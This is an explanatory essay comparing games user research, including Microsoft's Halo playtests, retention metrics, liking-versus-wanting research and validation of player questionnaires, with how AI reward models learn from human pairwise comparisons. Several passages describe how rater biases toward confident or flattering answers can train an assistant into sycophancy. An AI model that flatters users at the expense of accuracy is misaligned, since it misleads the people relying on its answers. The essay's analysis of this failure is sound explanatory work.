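# What Research on Player Enjoyment Teaches About Measuring What People Want from AI

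## Enjoyment, retention and reward models: what has to be measured

Games user research studies how people experience a video game, usually while it is still in development. Researchers watch players, question them, and analyse telemetry, the automatic logs of what players do. Developers of AI assistants do related work when they collect people's judgments of an assistant's answers, sometimes along with data on clicks and return visits, and train the assistant to give more of the kinds of answers that score well on these measures.

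A game studio wants to know whether its game is fun, and an AI developer wants to know whether an answer was good. Neither can observe this directly, so each measures something that usually goes along with it, such as a score out of ten, an hour of play or a thumbs-up, and hopes the two don't diverge. Studios and academics have spent more than two decades finding out when such measures fail to reflect players' enjoyment.

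### Asking players whether they had fun

Players' ratings tend to be a disappointing measure of enjoyment, though asking for them is the obvious method. Steve Bromley, who runs playtests for studios (sessions in which people from the intended audience play a game and report on it under set conditions), explains why in Games User Research's *Find the fun*. If players give a game eight out of ten, the team doesn't know whether eight is good, what earned it, or why the game lost the other two points. Bromley adds that the score may partly reflect how much players enjoyed visiting a secret lab and trying something unreleased. He does find such scores useful for comparing one level with another, or this month's version with last month's. Even then, a nearly finished game will probably outscore a rough one that would have been better once complete.

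*Why I hate fun*, by John Hopson, who led research on Halo and Destiny, is harsher. Hopson objects to averaging players' ratings of fun, though he accepts asking one player about it, which he likens to asking someone whether they feel too hot or too cold. Players want to please their hosts, and after walking through a lobby full of the studio's artwork and awards, they will call almost anything fun. Designers can't tell from a low average whether the game is too hard, too easy, confusing or dull. Averaging also discards what Hopson considers the useful part, which is how the players who loved the game differed from those who merely liked it in their weapons, their route across the map and their experience of the genre. He advises asking for the overall rating early, because players criticise the details more freely once they have complimented the game, and then ignoring that rating.

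The two essays offer opinions and report no data. Both writers have asked the question for years, and they agree that a fun score means very little on its own.

### Words, actions and bodies

Researchers can get three kinds of evidence about an experience: what people say, what they do, and how their bodies respond. Bodily signals appeal to researchers because they can be recorded continuously and don't depend on memory or politeness.

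Physical measurements and players' own accounts can disagree. In *Evaluating the Onboarding Phase of Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2017), Weigert Petersen, Thomsen and colleagues had 28 people play roughly the first seven minutes of three mobile games while sensors tracked their heartbeat and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. Afterwards the players drew a graph of their experience, filled in questionnaires, and talked through a video of their own play. In a strategy game called WinterForts, counter-attacks raised players' arousal, but the interviews showed that they were annoyed at having no control, not excited. 19 players complained about battles in which they waited for minutes while the game performed every action itself. Skin conductance measures how aroused a person is, but not whether they are enjoying the game. The interviews also showed that most WinterForts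 players thought the music improved the game, which the sensors would have missed.

When researchers ask matters as much as what they ask. A question before play measures expectations. An in-the-moment rating, given during the experience or immediately after it, records the feeling before it fades, though asking during play interrupts it and asking just afterwards already relies on memory. (Weigert Petersen and colleagues used the video replay partly because talking during play would have disturbed the sensors.) A delayed rating comes after the person has lived with the results. By then memory has faded and other things have happened, but the person knows some facts that weren't available earlier. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax form can judge at once whether the reply was clear and friendly, but only finds out whether it was right when the tax office writes back.

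### Retention and daily active users

Studios rely heavily on measures of what people do, especially whether they return. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as one, seven or thirty days. If 1,000 people install a game on Monday and 286 of them open it on Tuesday, its one-day retention is 28.6%. Weigert Petersen and colleagues cite that figure as the general estimate for mobile games, but warn that few verified sources exist. Daily active users is the number of different people who open the product on a given day. It includes both newcomers and regulars, so an advertising campaign can raise it while retention falls.

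Studios like these numbers because they are cheap to collect. The servers already log every session, so nobody has to recruit players or book a lab. The logs cover every player continuously, which lets a studio compare this week's version with last week's. The numbers also track revenue. The studio behind a free-to-play game spends money to attract each player and recovers it through advertisements and in-game purchases, which requires players to stay past the opening minutes. Retention also avoids Hopson's politeness problem, since people who open a game when they are alone aren't doing it to spare the designer's feelings.

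The logs don't record why players leave or return. Players may leave a mobile game because a rival appeared, because the game didn't match the advertisement that brought them to it, or because the first few minutes bored them, and the retention figure is the same in each case. Players who return may do so because they enjoyed playing the day before, or despite getting little pleasure from the game and feeling some regret.

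### Liking and wanting

The idea that an animal can pursue something more without enjoying it more, or enjoy it without pursuing it, comes from experiments on rats. In the 1980s most researchers, including the University of Michigan psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* describes the experiment that changed Berridge and Robinson's minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge their pleasure from their faces, whether or not they work for food. The experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the rats' reward circuits and expected the lip-licking to fade. The rats stopped seeking food altogether, but when the experimenters put sugar solution in their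 mouths, their faces showed as much pleasure as before. In a later study, electrical stimulation of the same circuits quadrupled the rats' drive to eat without increasing their enjoyment.

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts. Wanting is the drive to seek or continue an experience, and it can persist when liking falls. Berridge and Robinson usually put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean an urge triggered by cues, which can conflict with what a person wants on reflection. A recovering addict may sincerely want to abstain and still "want" the drug.

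People can even be unaware of the urge. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study in which cocaine users chose between two buttons, one delivering saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

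According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-reactive to cues in vulnerable people, sometimes for years, while liking stays flat or declines. The theory aims to explain compulsive use, which continues against the person's own wishes or despite harm they recognise. Most users do not become addicted; Robinson and Berridge put the rate at 25–40% among people who try heroin.

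It is unclear how much of this applies to someone playing a phone game. Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory for drugs and now extend it to some people with behavioural addictions, citing brain-imaging studies of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, among others. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review, treats internet gaming disorder as a boundary case because a game supplies neither a drug nor food, so its cues must get their pull from learning.

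The harder problem is measurement. Adults can fake a facial expression, so researchers need some other sign of liking, and the substitutes have given contradictory results. Pool (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, traces much of the confusion to expected pleasantness. People asked how much they want a chocolate may report how pleasant they expect it to be, which is neither the urge to eat it nor the pleasure of eating it. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) points out that measuring the urge by effort confounds the motive with the behaviour. A studio that measures wanting by return visits cannot then use wanting to explain those visits. The brain chemistry is also less clear-cut in people than in animals. Opioids belong to the liking system in the animal work, but in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*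 (2021) a drug that blocks them lowered volunteers' ratings of how much they wanted everyday items such as batteries and candles.

Questionnaires have nonetheless found a difference between pleasure and urges in ordinary media use. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, asked 411 young adults how much pleasure social media gave them and how strong their urges to use it were. The two measures had a correlation of 0.38 but predicted different outcomes.

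| What the study predicted | Variation that liking explained | Further variation that wanting explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Frequency of checking | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Score for problematic use | 5.4% | 12.4% |

Liking was entered into the calculation first, so any overlap between liking and wanting was counted under liking, which makes the figures in the right-hand column more impressive. Time spent was associated mostly with liking, while checking and problematic use were associated mostly with wanting. This study did not test games, but if they follow the same pattern, a count of how often players return reflects wanting more than a count of hours does. However, the percentages are small, and a survey at a single point in time cannot show cause and effect.

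Gaming does appear in a survey by File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*. They asked 749 adults which of fourteen substances and activities they had overdone in the past year, then had them imagine the moments before, during and after each one. The survey measured wanting by how much willpower people thought they would need to resist, and liking by how they expected to feel. Wanting rose with the intensity of use at all three times, while liking barely changed. But the questionnaire only covered things people thought they had overdone, so it left out heavy players who are content with their hobby. There is decent evidence, then, that people answer questions about wanting and liking differently for everyday media, but the claim that the dopamine mechanism seen in rats produces those answers is much less well supported.

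### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers of AI assistants have mostly measured what people want by having them choose between answers. In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without scoring either. People cannot judge every answer produced in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to approximate their judgments. It assigns each answer a number, r, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers with a high r.

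A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the choices to the numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses recorded choices to learn the scores. For each choice, the algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person picked. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all comparisons.

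A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure. If answer A wins, it may be good or just less bad than the alternative. Bromley's eight out of ten has the same problem, and he also resorts to comparison.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the Bradley-Terry formula to contests between players, where each player has a fixed ability and luck decides the single match. Applied to answers, the formula assumes that a rater's valuation of each answer is stable and that each choice includes some random noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions and adds that real preferences often violate them. One number has to sum up everything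 the rater cares about, so accuracy, brevity and warmth all trade off on a single scale. Preferences must also be transitive. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time. The model cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that it doesn't matter which rater made the choice.

That last assumption causes problems when raters differ. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. The formula turns this into a gap of about 0.41, whether every rater was close to indifferent or 60% of them loved A and 40% couldn't stand it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons yield one score that depends on who did the rating and how the developer combined their choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". Hopson's complaint about average fun scores applies here too, but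 an AI developer goes further than a game studio by training the product on the average instead of only reporting it.

Raters also make systematic mistakes. They work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters share a bias, collecting more comparisons will not remove it, and the reward model will learn it as part of what makes an answer good. This can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

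The formula also has no term for when the person chose. Raters usually choose right after reading, so their choice is an in-the-moment rating by someone who will never act on the answer. A user who chose a week later, after following the advice, could easily prefer the other answer, yet both choices would enter the formula in the same way.

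## Microsoft's playtest labs: rating the fun of the first hour

Microsoft's games division built much of its research around in-the-moment ratings. Since the late 1990s, its researchers have worked on both the usability of games and their "enjoyability" (Gunn, Hagen and colleagues, 2017, *Applied User Research in Games*). One of their main methods is the consumer playtest, designed to make players' opinions reliable enough for designers to act on. Davis, Steury and Pagulayan (2005) explain in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game* how they developed it and why they were dissatisfied with the alternatives.

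A focus group of six to twelve people usually discusses the idea for a game rather than the game itself, and one or two talkative members can take over. A survey of people who already own a game mixes those who finished it with those who gave up early. Beta testers, who volunteer to play unfinished versions for hours at home, are mostly experts. Usability tests, where a researcher watches a handful of people play, are much better at showing where players go wrong. In tests of the first Halo, a shooting game, novices fired from much further away than the designers had intended. They got through the mission this way, but it was designed to be most fun at close range. The designers changed the aiming marker so that it turned red only when the player was nearer, and made distant enemies run for cover. But if two people out of eight struggle with a mission, a studio can't conclude that a quarter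 of its customers will.

### How the playtest works

Researchers begin with a profile of the people the game is for. For a basketball game, that might mean people who play sports games, especially basketball games, but haven't played this one. They invite 25 to 35 of them from a database of players and use a questionnaire on arrival to confirm that each person fits. Everyone sits in the same room at identical equipment, wearing headphones and unable to see what the others are doing. Moderators give everyone the same instructions, to play as they would at home, and then mostly leave them alone.

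After about an hour of solo play, the players answer questions on a computer. Most tests include standard questions about overall fun, pace, graphics, sound and controls. The researchers add questions specific to the genre, such as how sensitive the steering felt in a racing game, and to the game itself, such as how much fun a certain quest was. Open questions about what people liked and disliked help explain the scores.

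Davis and colleagues concentrate on the first hour because people who dislike a game often abandon it almost immediately. Testing an hour of play also takes little time. A large lab can seat many players together and finish in a few hours, while thirty usability sessions of two hours each would take 60 hours.

### Why 70% approval needs a comparison

Davis and colleagues compare each playtest result with results for similar games, for last year's edition or for an earlier build of the same game, and they keep the wording of the questions constant to make these comparisons possible. They give the example of a basketball game in which 70% of players say they liked the character animations. A studio deciding whether to spend money on better animations can learn little from that figure alone. If other basketball games usually get 85%, the animations are a weakness, but if they usually get 50%,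 the studio should spend the money on something else.

Comparing builds also corrects for some of the politeness that Hopson complains about. If politeness adds a point to every score, the difference between two builds is still correct. Comparison doesn't correct for a bias that favours one build, which can happen when one is more polished.

Even with a comparison, a test with 30 players can reveal only large differences in yes-or-no answers. If 21 of the 30 like the animations, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. If 30 players try each of two builds and approval is around 70%, the approval rates have to differ by roughly 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Average ratings on a scale can reveal somewhat smaller differences.

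### Brute Force

The paper's main example is Brute Force, a squad combat game for the Xbox. Early usability tests found a problem with aiming. The crosshairs widened while the player was moving, to show that shots would be less accurate, and a circle closed around them as the player locked on to a target. Players didn't notice the crosshairs changing and misunderstood the circle. None of them managed to use the lock, and they died often. The team removed the lock, along with most of the feedback about movement, and players in later playtests said that aiming was fun.

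Towards the end of production, the team now worried that players were taking too long to discover the more interesting parts of the game. Researchers ran a playtest in which people played the missions in their planned order from the beginning. Players spent much longer on the second mission than the designers had intended, and found it too long, too linear and too restricting. The team shortened it and moved later missions, which they expected to be more fun, closer to the start. In a second playtest, players rated the new order as more fun than the earlier group had rated the old one.

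The retest makes this better evidence than a single score would have been. However, Davis and colleagues don't report the ratings or the number of players, and because the team made two changes at once, we can't tell whether the shorter mission or the new order helped more. The playtest also covers only the first hour, so moving the most enjoyable missions into that hour will raise the score even if the game as a whole is no better. The move may still be sensible, since players who quit early never reach the later missions. But a first-hour test can't measure how the change affected the hours that lost those missions.

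### TRUE: logs, questions and video together

A questionnaire at the end of an hour can show that players disliked a mission without showing which part. In the standard playtest nobody interviews the players or records the session, which Davis and colleagues count as a limitation. Microsoft's researchers addressed this with TRUE (Tracking Real-Time User Experience), a system they described in a 2008 paper. TRUE logs each event in a game and its circumstances. For a crash in a racing game, these include the car, the difficulty setting and the position on the track. Players also answer short questions during the session, such as whether the last race was fun or too difficult. The system records video linked to the log, so a researcher who sees a cluster of crashes can go straight to the footage.

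The researchers used TRUE to look for unintended jumps in difficulty in the single-player part of Halo 2. They recruited 44 people who had played other shooters, and most of them finished the game. Every three minutes the game paused to show them a question about its difficulty. The researchers found in the logs that players died far more often in the tenth mission than in any other. They narrowed the problem to one area, sorted the deaths there by cause and watched the recordings. The designers then changed where enemies appeared and how they behaved.

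Deaths at the trouble spots fell steeply in a second test, which raised the opposite worry that the fight was now too easy. The researchers could not tell from the logs, because a low death count could mean either a well-judged fight or a dull one, but they could tell from the players' answers. Only 4% said the fight was too easy, while 74% said it was about right and that they were making good progress.

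For Halo 3 the work grew to about 600 players and more than 3,000 hours of play. *That's Entertainment*, by Wixon and Pagulayan, presents it as a partnership between research and design. Researchers mapped where players died, recorded their progress at fixed intervals, and asked every few minutes how engaged or frustrated they were. In one level, players kept running out of ammunition even though the designers had left plenty of it around. The data showed that many were shooting at enemies too far away, so the team made the aiming marker change colour when a target came into range, much as it had in the first Halo.

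In another study, the researchers used TRUE outside the lab to follow ten thousand people who played the shooter Shadowrun on their own consoles over about four months. Players came to prefer one of the four character types, the Elf, and those who chose it won more. Some weapons were ineffective at nearly every distance. The designers adjusted the Elf and the weapons. Both problems would have been hard to find in an hour of play.

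Combining the three kinds of record helped designers find and fix problems, but it was less useful for measuring enjoyment. In the Halo 2 study, researchers asked players about difficulty, and a player can think a fight is the right difficulty and still not enjoy it. Stopping the game every three minutes also changes the experience the researchers are trying to measure.

### The Halo 2 matchmaking study

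In 2003, Pagulayan and Hopson, the two Microsoft researchers assigned full-time to Halo 2, gave its developer, Bungie, very bad advice. Hopson tells the story in *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2*, an essay for the games site Polygon.

Most online games at the time left players to find their own opponents. Players scrolled through a list of lobbies, or of servers sortable by connection delay, as a member of Bungie recalls in Game Informer's *What it was like to launch Halo 2* (2020). A lobby's creator chose the maps and rules, could announce "no snipers" in the description, and could throw out anyone who played the wrong way. Bungie wanted to replace this with matchmaking, in which players would pick only a general type of match, such as a free-for-all or a large team battle, and the system would choose the map, the exact rules and the opponents.

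The researchers wanted to know whether players would understand something so unfamiliar, so they tested it early, using written descriptions and sketches of the menus. Participants saw several ways of playing online, including matchmaking and private games, but not the traditional lobbies. They understood matchmaking well, but almost all of them hated it. They wanted the control that lobbies gave them, and they found it creepy to have to press one button and trust the studio.

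Hopson and Pagulayan told Bungie that players hated the design and that the studio should consider other approaches. After some heated arguments, Bungie kept matchmaking. One of its designers later told Hopson privately that no result from the study could have changed the team's mind.

Halo 2 came out in 2004 and was the most popular multiplayer game on Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, for almost two years. Over six years, more than 6.6 million people played it online for a total of over 499 million hours, or about 75 hours each. Matchmaking became the standard for later games, and Hopson calls the study the biggest miss of his career.

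Hopson's explanation is that participants were doing affective forecasting, or predicting how they would feel in a situation they hadn't experienced. People do this badly even for events as large as winning the lottery. Fewer than 16% of Americans had broadband at the time, and most of the participants had only played against people on a local network or in a dormitory. They knew what they would lose without lobbies, but they had never had a fair match drawn from a large online population, so they had nothing to weigh against the loss.

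Hopson also blames himself and Pagulayan, who knew the research on affective forecasting but didn't think they were asking for forecasts. They had asked whether players would understand the matchmaking system, and they got a sound answer. But when participants also offered opinions, the researchers passed these on as facts about how players would feel after using the system. Hopson thinks the opinions were still useful as a record of what some people would say when they first heard about matchmaking, and that the team could have used them to work on a better introduction.

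Pagulayan's 2005 paper warns that people's judgments of a concept can differ dramatically from their judgments of the same concept once someone has built it. The warning fits this case closely, though it is about focus groups and the paper doesn't mention matchmaking. A standard playtest might not have fixed the study anyway, because participants play alone and matchmaking needs many people online to work well. When Microsoft executives resisted other new multiplayer features, Bungie made a video simulating playing with friends, but Hopson doubts that a video would have worked for matchmaking.

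It is harder to show that players enjoyed matchmaking more than they would have enjoyed lobbies. Nobody released a version of Halo 2 with lobbies, and some people may have put up with matchmaking because they loved the rest of the game. Hopson's figures count players and hours, which measure use rather than enjoyment. His essay is also one participant's account, written long afterwards, though five other people helped to refresh his memory. It still gives good reason to think that near-unanimous rejection of matchmaking on paper was a poor guide to whether players would accept it once they could try it.

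### What sensors add

Sensors avoid the problem of forecasting because they record the body's reaction as it happens. Skin conductance shows only how aroused someone is, as the annoyed players of WinterForts demonstrated. Facial muscle activity gives some indication of whether the feeling is pleasant. In *Affective Ludology, Flow and Immersion in a First-Person Shooter* (2010), the experimenters attached small gel-filled electrodes over a cheek muscle used in smiling, a muscle around the eye and a muscle that draws the brows together in a frown. They put two more on the player's palm to measure skin conductance.

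These recordings can reveal reactions that a designer wouldn't guess. In one experiment, players' faces showed pleasure at some events that were bad for them, as long as they were actively taking part at the time. When they were passive, they showed mild displeasure at bad events, which fits the complaints about the automatic battles in WinterForts.

Practical problems limit how much studios can use these sensors. *Affective Game Computing* (2023), a survey of the field, says that sensors must leave players comfortable and free to move. It adds that players concentrate so hard that their faces become less expressive, which makes cameras that read facial expressions less useful. *Psychophysiological Correlations with Gameplay Experience Dimensions* (2010) notes that studios may lack the time and resources to record facial muscle activity or scan brains, and looks instead at heart rate and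 skin conductance, which are among the easiest measures to deploy. These mainly track arousal, so the sensors that are easiest for studios to use reveal the least about whether players are enjoying themselves.

Sensors therefore have a supporting role. *Using physiological measures in conjunction with other UX approaches for better understanding* (2011) argues for combining them with other methods of finding problems in a game. A researcher can use a sudden rise in skin conductance to choose which moment to replay and ask about, but the player still has to explain the reaction. A studio that already logs every death and asks questions every few minutes has easier ways of finding such moments. Some studios have been interested anyway. Valve (2009), the maker of Half-Life, listed physiological measurements among its technical approaches in slides on playtesting.

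### What one hour cannot show

Most players won't get bored within an hour if a game starts well. An hour is also too short to form a habit, which takes repeated play over days or weeks, and players usually have nothing to regret by the end of it. Someone who stays up until three on a work night to finish a level may enjoy every minute but wish the next morning that they had gone to bed.

Davis and colleagues acknowledge that much play happens after the period they test. They sometimes test a later mission by giving people a short tutorial and starting them there, but these players haven't spent the previous ten hours doing similar things. They were also experimenting with diaries that players would keep as they advanced through a game, which could record boredom as it set in.

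Playing in a lab also removes most of the choice about whether to play. People show that they want to play a game by picking it up instead of doing something else, but a playtester has already agreed to spend the hour on it. Playtesters can still show strong dislike. During an early playtest of the first Halo, more than half of the players asked whether they could stop and go home, and the designers made it an early priority to fix whatever was driving them away. A lab session offers no comparable sign that a player can't stop playing.

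The playtest therefore measures something close to liking and very little of wanting. It can't distinguish satisfaction from compulsion, because an hour is too short for anyone to become a compulsive player. The paper doesn't sharply separate liking from wanting. In discussing what makes games fun, Davis and colleagues note that schedules of reinforcement (rules about when a game gives rewards) are key to keeping players engaged. That claim is about persistence and leaves open how much pleasure players get.

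Microsoft later collected much more data on what people do after the first hour. Phillips, in *Peering into the Black Box of Player Behavior*, describes a Player Experience Panel that records how long people play, when they quit and which modes they choose, for every game on Xbox Live. According to GameSpot's *360 achievements unlock developer tips, DLC dates*, the team used achievements, the awards players earn at set points in a game, to see how far panel members got in Halo 3 and Battlefield: Bad Company before they stopped. Microsoft hoped to identify what made them quit and keep it out of its own games. These records cover weeks or months of real choices, but as with other telemetry, researchers can't use them to tell contented players from compulsive ones.

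The obvious remedy is to question the same players repeatedly while logging what they do. Drachen, Canossa and Sørensen (2013), in *Gameplay Metrics in Game User Research*, report that many developers had begun combining logs with questionnaires, interviews and recordings, though mostly to improve the design of their games. A studio whose income depends on people continuing to play has less reason to find out whether they are glad to have spent two months on a game. Microsoft Research's *Xbox Research* (2019) describes the group's focus as "ongoing engagement and enjoyment", though the two don't always go together.

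### Rating an AI answer before acting on it

Like the participants in the matchmaking study, many people who rate an assistant's answer have to guess whether it will help. If someone asks how to request a pay rise, their rating of the advice is partly a prediction of how the conversation with their manager will go.

None of the Microsoft studies involved AI raters, but by analogy they suggest where ratings are likely to go wrong. In 2003 the participants could see the drawbacks of matchmaking immediately, but found the benefits hard to imagine. Some good AI answers also ask for effort before they bring any benefit, such as telling a student to restructure an essay or explaining a method instead of just supplying the result. Flattery feels good immediately, and any damage it does usually comes after the rating. Raters who give too little weight to consequences they haven't felt yet will tend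 to favour the flattering answer, which is one way sycophancy can arise.

Asking for pairwise comparisons wouldn't correct this. Each answer provides a baseline for the other, which deals with the problem of the 70% figure, but the rater is still guessing about the effects of both. Strong agreement among raters wouldn't be reassuring either. The participants in the matchmaking study agreed almost completely, and their agreement made Hopson and Pagulayan more confident in the wrong recommendation. If 95% of raters prefer one answer on first reading, a developer knows which answer makes the better first impression but may still know little about which would have served people better.

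Raters can judge an answer more reliably when they can try it out. They can run a program or check a calculation before choosing, as a playtester plays a game before rating it, although a program that works today may be hard to maintain next year. When raters can't try an answer out, a developer could at least ask them separately what it was like to read and how they expect it to turn out, and treat the second reply as a guess. Asking again once they know the outcome would be better, though training on those later judgments has its own difficulties.

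## Need-satisfaction questionnaires: asking what players get from a game

Microsoft's standard playtest questions didn't show what players got out of playing. Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006) tried to measure this directly in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*. They argued that games attract people by meeting psychological needs that everyone also has outside games, and they wrote a questionnaire, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction scale (PENS), to measure how well a given game meets those needs.

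### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

The argument rests on self-determination theory, an account of motivation that Ryan had been developing with Edward Deci since about 1980. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs. Competence is feeling effective at something challenging. Autonomy is feeling that you are acting willingly, out of interest or because the activity matters to you. Relatedness is feeling connected to other people. In this theory, activities that satisfy these needs are motivating in themselves and improve people's well-being. A fun score doesn't show whether the fun did the player any good, so a measure with a theoretical link to well-being would be an advance.

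In PENS, players rate a few statements about each need from 1 to 7. The competence statements cover how capable players felt and whether the game kept them alert without overwhelming them. The autonomy statements cover whether they did things in the game out of interest and whether they felt pressured. The relatedness statements cover how fulfilling they find the relationships they form in the game. Other statements cover presence (the feeling of being inside the game world) and how easily the controls come to mind.

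### What need satisfaction predicted

In the first of four studies, 89 undergraduates played Super Mario 64 for 20 minutes. Those who felt more competent and more autonomous enjoyed it more. The researchers then let them keep playing or switch to another popular game, and 31 stayed and 54 switched. Feeling competent predicted who stayed, but feeling autonomous didn't.

The second study compared two adventure games, the highly rated Zelda: The Ocarina of Time and the poorly rated A Bug's Life. The 50 students enjoyed Zelda more (4.56 versus 3.60 on the seven-point scale), and differences in how competent and autonomous they felt accounted for the gap. Easy controls were associated with enjoyment only in Zelda. Ryan and colleagues concluded that good controls let players get into a game but can't make it enjoyable on their own.

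In the third study, 58 students played a different game in each of up to four sessions, so the researchers could compare each student's reactions to different games. Adding competence and autonomy to the statistical model cut the unexplained variation in a student's enjoyment from 2.80 to 0.85, a drop of about 70%.

The fourth study added relatedness by surveying 730 members of an online community about multiplayer online games. It also included a rival questionnaire by Nick Yee, which measures motives such as achievement (the desire to gain power, compete and master the game). The table gives standardised coefficients. The 0.49 in the first row means that players who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored about half a standard deviation higher on enjoyment, with the other measures held constant. Coefficients between −0.07 and 0.07 are indistinguishable from zero.

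| Outcome | Competence | Autonomy | Relatedness | Achievement motive | Variation the whole model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 45% |
| Mood after play | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.21 | 21% |
| Months of play planned | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 10% |
| Hours per week | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 11% |

Need satisfaction therefore predicted enjoyment well and future play rather poorly. The last column also includes the effects of gender and Yee's motives, so the needs alone explain somewhat less. The achievement column is the most relevant to whether playing time can be trusted. Players with a strong achievement motive played for more hours and felt worse afterwards, while players who felt autonomous felt better afterwards but played no longer. A studio that judged its game by hours would count the first group as a success and overlook the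 second.

The 45% and 70% figures are probably too high. Each player rated both need satisfaction and enjoyment, usually within minutes, and someone who is pleased with a game will tend to agree with every favourable statement about it. Some of the statements are also close in meaning. "I did things in the game because they interested me" counts towards autonomy, while "I thought the game was boring" counts against enjoyment. The choice at the end of the Mario session avoids much of this problem because it recorded what people did, and only one of the two needs predicted that choice.

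The evidence on well-being is weaker still. On average, players had less energy after nearly every game in the first three studies, and their mood didn't change. Their self-esteem rose after Zelda but fell after all four games in the third study. Players who felt competent did better than the others, and in the Mario study competence predicted the change in self-esteem with a coefficient of 0.52. But these changes happened within an hour, and Ryan and colleagues say they did not examine long-term effects or addiction.

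### How to test a questionnaire

A set of questions that looks sensible may not measure anything in particular, so researchers run several checks before trusting the scores.

They usually begin with reliability. If five statements all measure autonomy, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises this. When the statements vary about equally, with k statements and an average correlation of r between them,

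alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The autonomy statements in the Mario study had an alpha of 0.66, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of only about 0.28. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of 0.7 or more. Ten statements with the same weak correlation would reach 0.80, so a long questionnaire can look reliable without containing better questions. Alpha can also be high when the statements cover two topics but are scored as one. A second kind of reliability is stability, which means that the same person should give similar answers about the same experience a few weeks later.

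The next check is factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together. If PENS works, the competence statements should form one group and the autonomy statements another, whichever game people have played. Otherwise, a researcher who compares two games on "competence" may be comparing different things.

The hardest check is validity, or whether the scale measures what it is supposed to measure, and PENS has some problems here. One of its competence statements is that the player's ability matched the game's challenges. Ballou, Denisova and colleagues (2024), in *The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)*, point out that PENS therefore can't properly test whether well-balanced difficulty makes players feel competent, because the competence score already includes a rating of that balance. When Denisova, Nordin and Cairns (2016) gave 270 players PENS, a questionnaire about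 immersion and another about engagement, scores on all three overlapped heavily, which raises the broader concern that each largely measures how absorbed people were in the game.

### The Game Experience Questionnaire

Many researchers skipped these checks. For years they often used the Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ), which Wijnand IJsselsteijn and colleagues built from focus groups and surveys of frequent players. It measured competence, immersion, flow, tension, challenge, positive feelings and negative feelings. IJsselsteijn's team never published a detailed report on how they developed the questionnaire or how well it performed, and other researchers kept citing a "manuscript in preparation".

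Brühlmann and Schmid (2015) compared the GEQ and PENS in *How to Measure the Game Experience?*. They had 447 people play two simple games for three minutes each and fill in both questionnaires after each game. They left out relatedness because neither game had other players or characters. The PENS statements fell into the expected groups. To check whether the groups were the same for both games, Brühlmann and Schmid computed a congruence coefficient, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0.95 or more counts as equal. PENS scored between 0.95 and 0.99. The GEQ's seven groups scored between 0.56 and 0.94 and weren't the seven its creators had described. In the first game, all five competence statements were in one group with most of the statements about positive feelings and a couple about immersion.

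A designer who changes a level and sees the GEQ's competence score go up therefore can't tell whether players felt more skilful or simply liked the level more. Brühlmann and Schmid allow that the questionnaire might still predict enjoyment or sales, but it can't be trusted to distinguish between the experiences its scales are named after.

This result alone might not have settled the matter, because three minutes is a very short time to play a game. Law, Brühlmann and Mekler (2018), in *Systematic Review and Validation of the Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ)*, then tested the GEQ on 633 people and found no evidence for its seven-part structure. They also reviewed 73 publications that had used the GEQ or its variants, and found misleading citations and inconsistent reporting of how well it had performed. Another group tested both the GEQ and PENS the same year and couldn't fully support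 either structure, though PENS did better.

Researchers kept using the GEQ despite the evidence against it. *The BIRAFFE2 Experiment* (2020), a study of players' emotional reactions, gave the questionnaire to its 103 participants and remarked in passing that nobody had confirmed the seven factors.

### Separating how a game works from what it means

Even when a need score is sound, a designer who learns that players report little sense of competence still has to guess which part of the game to change. Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Development and validation of the player experience inventory*. They consulted 64 specialists in games user research and tested the resulting inventory on 529 people.

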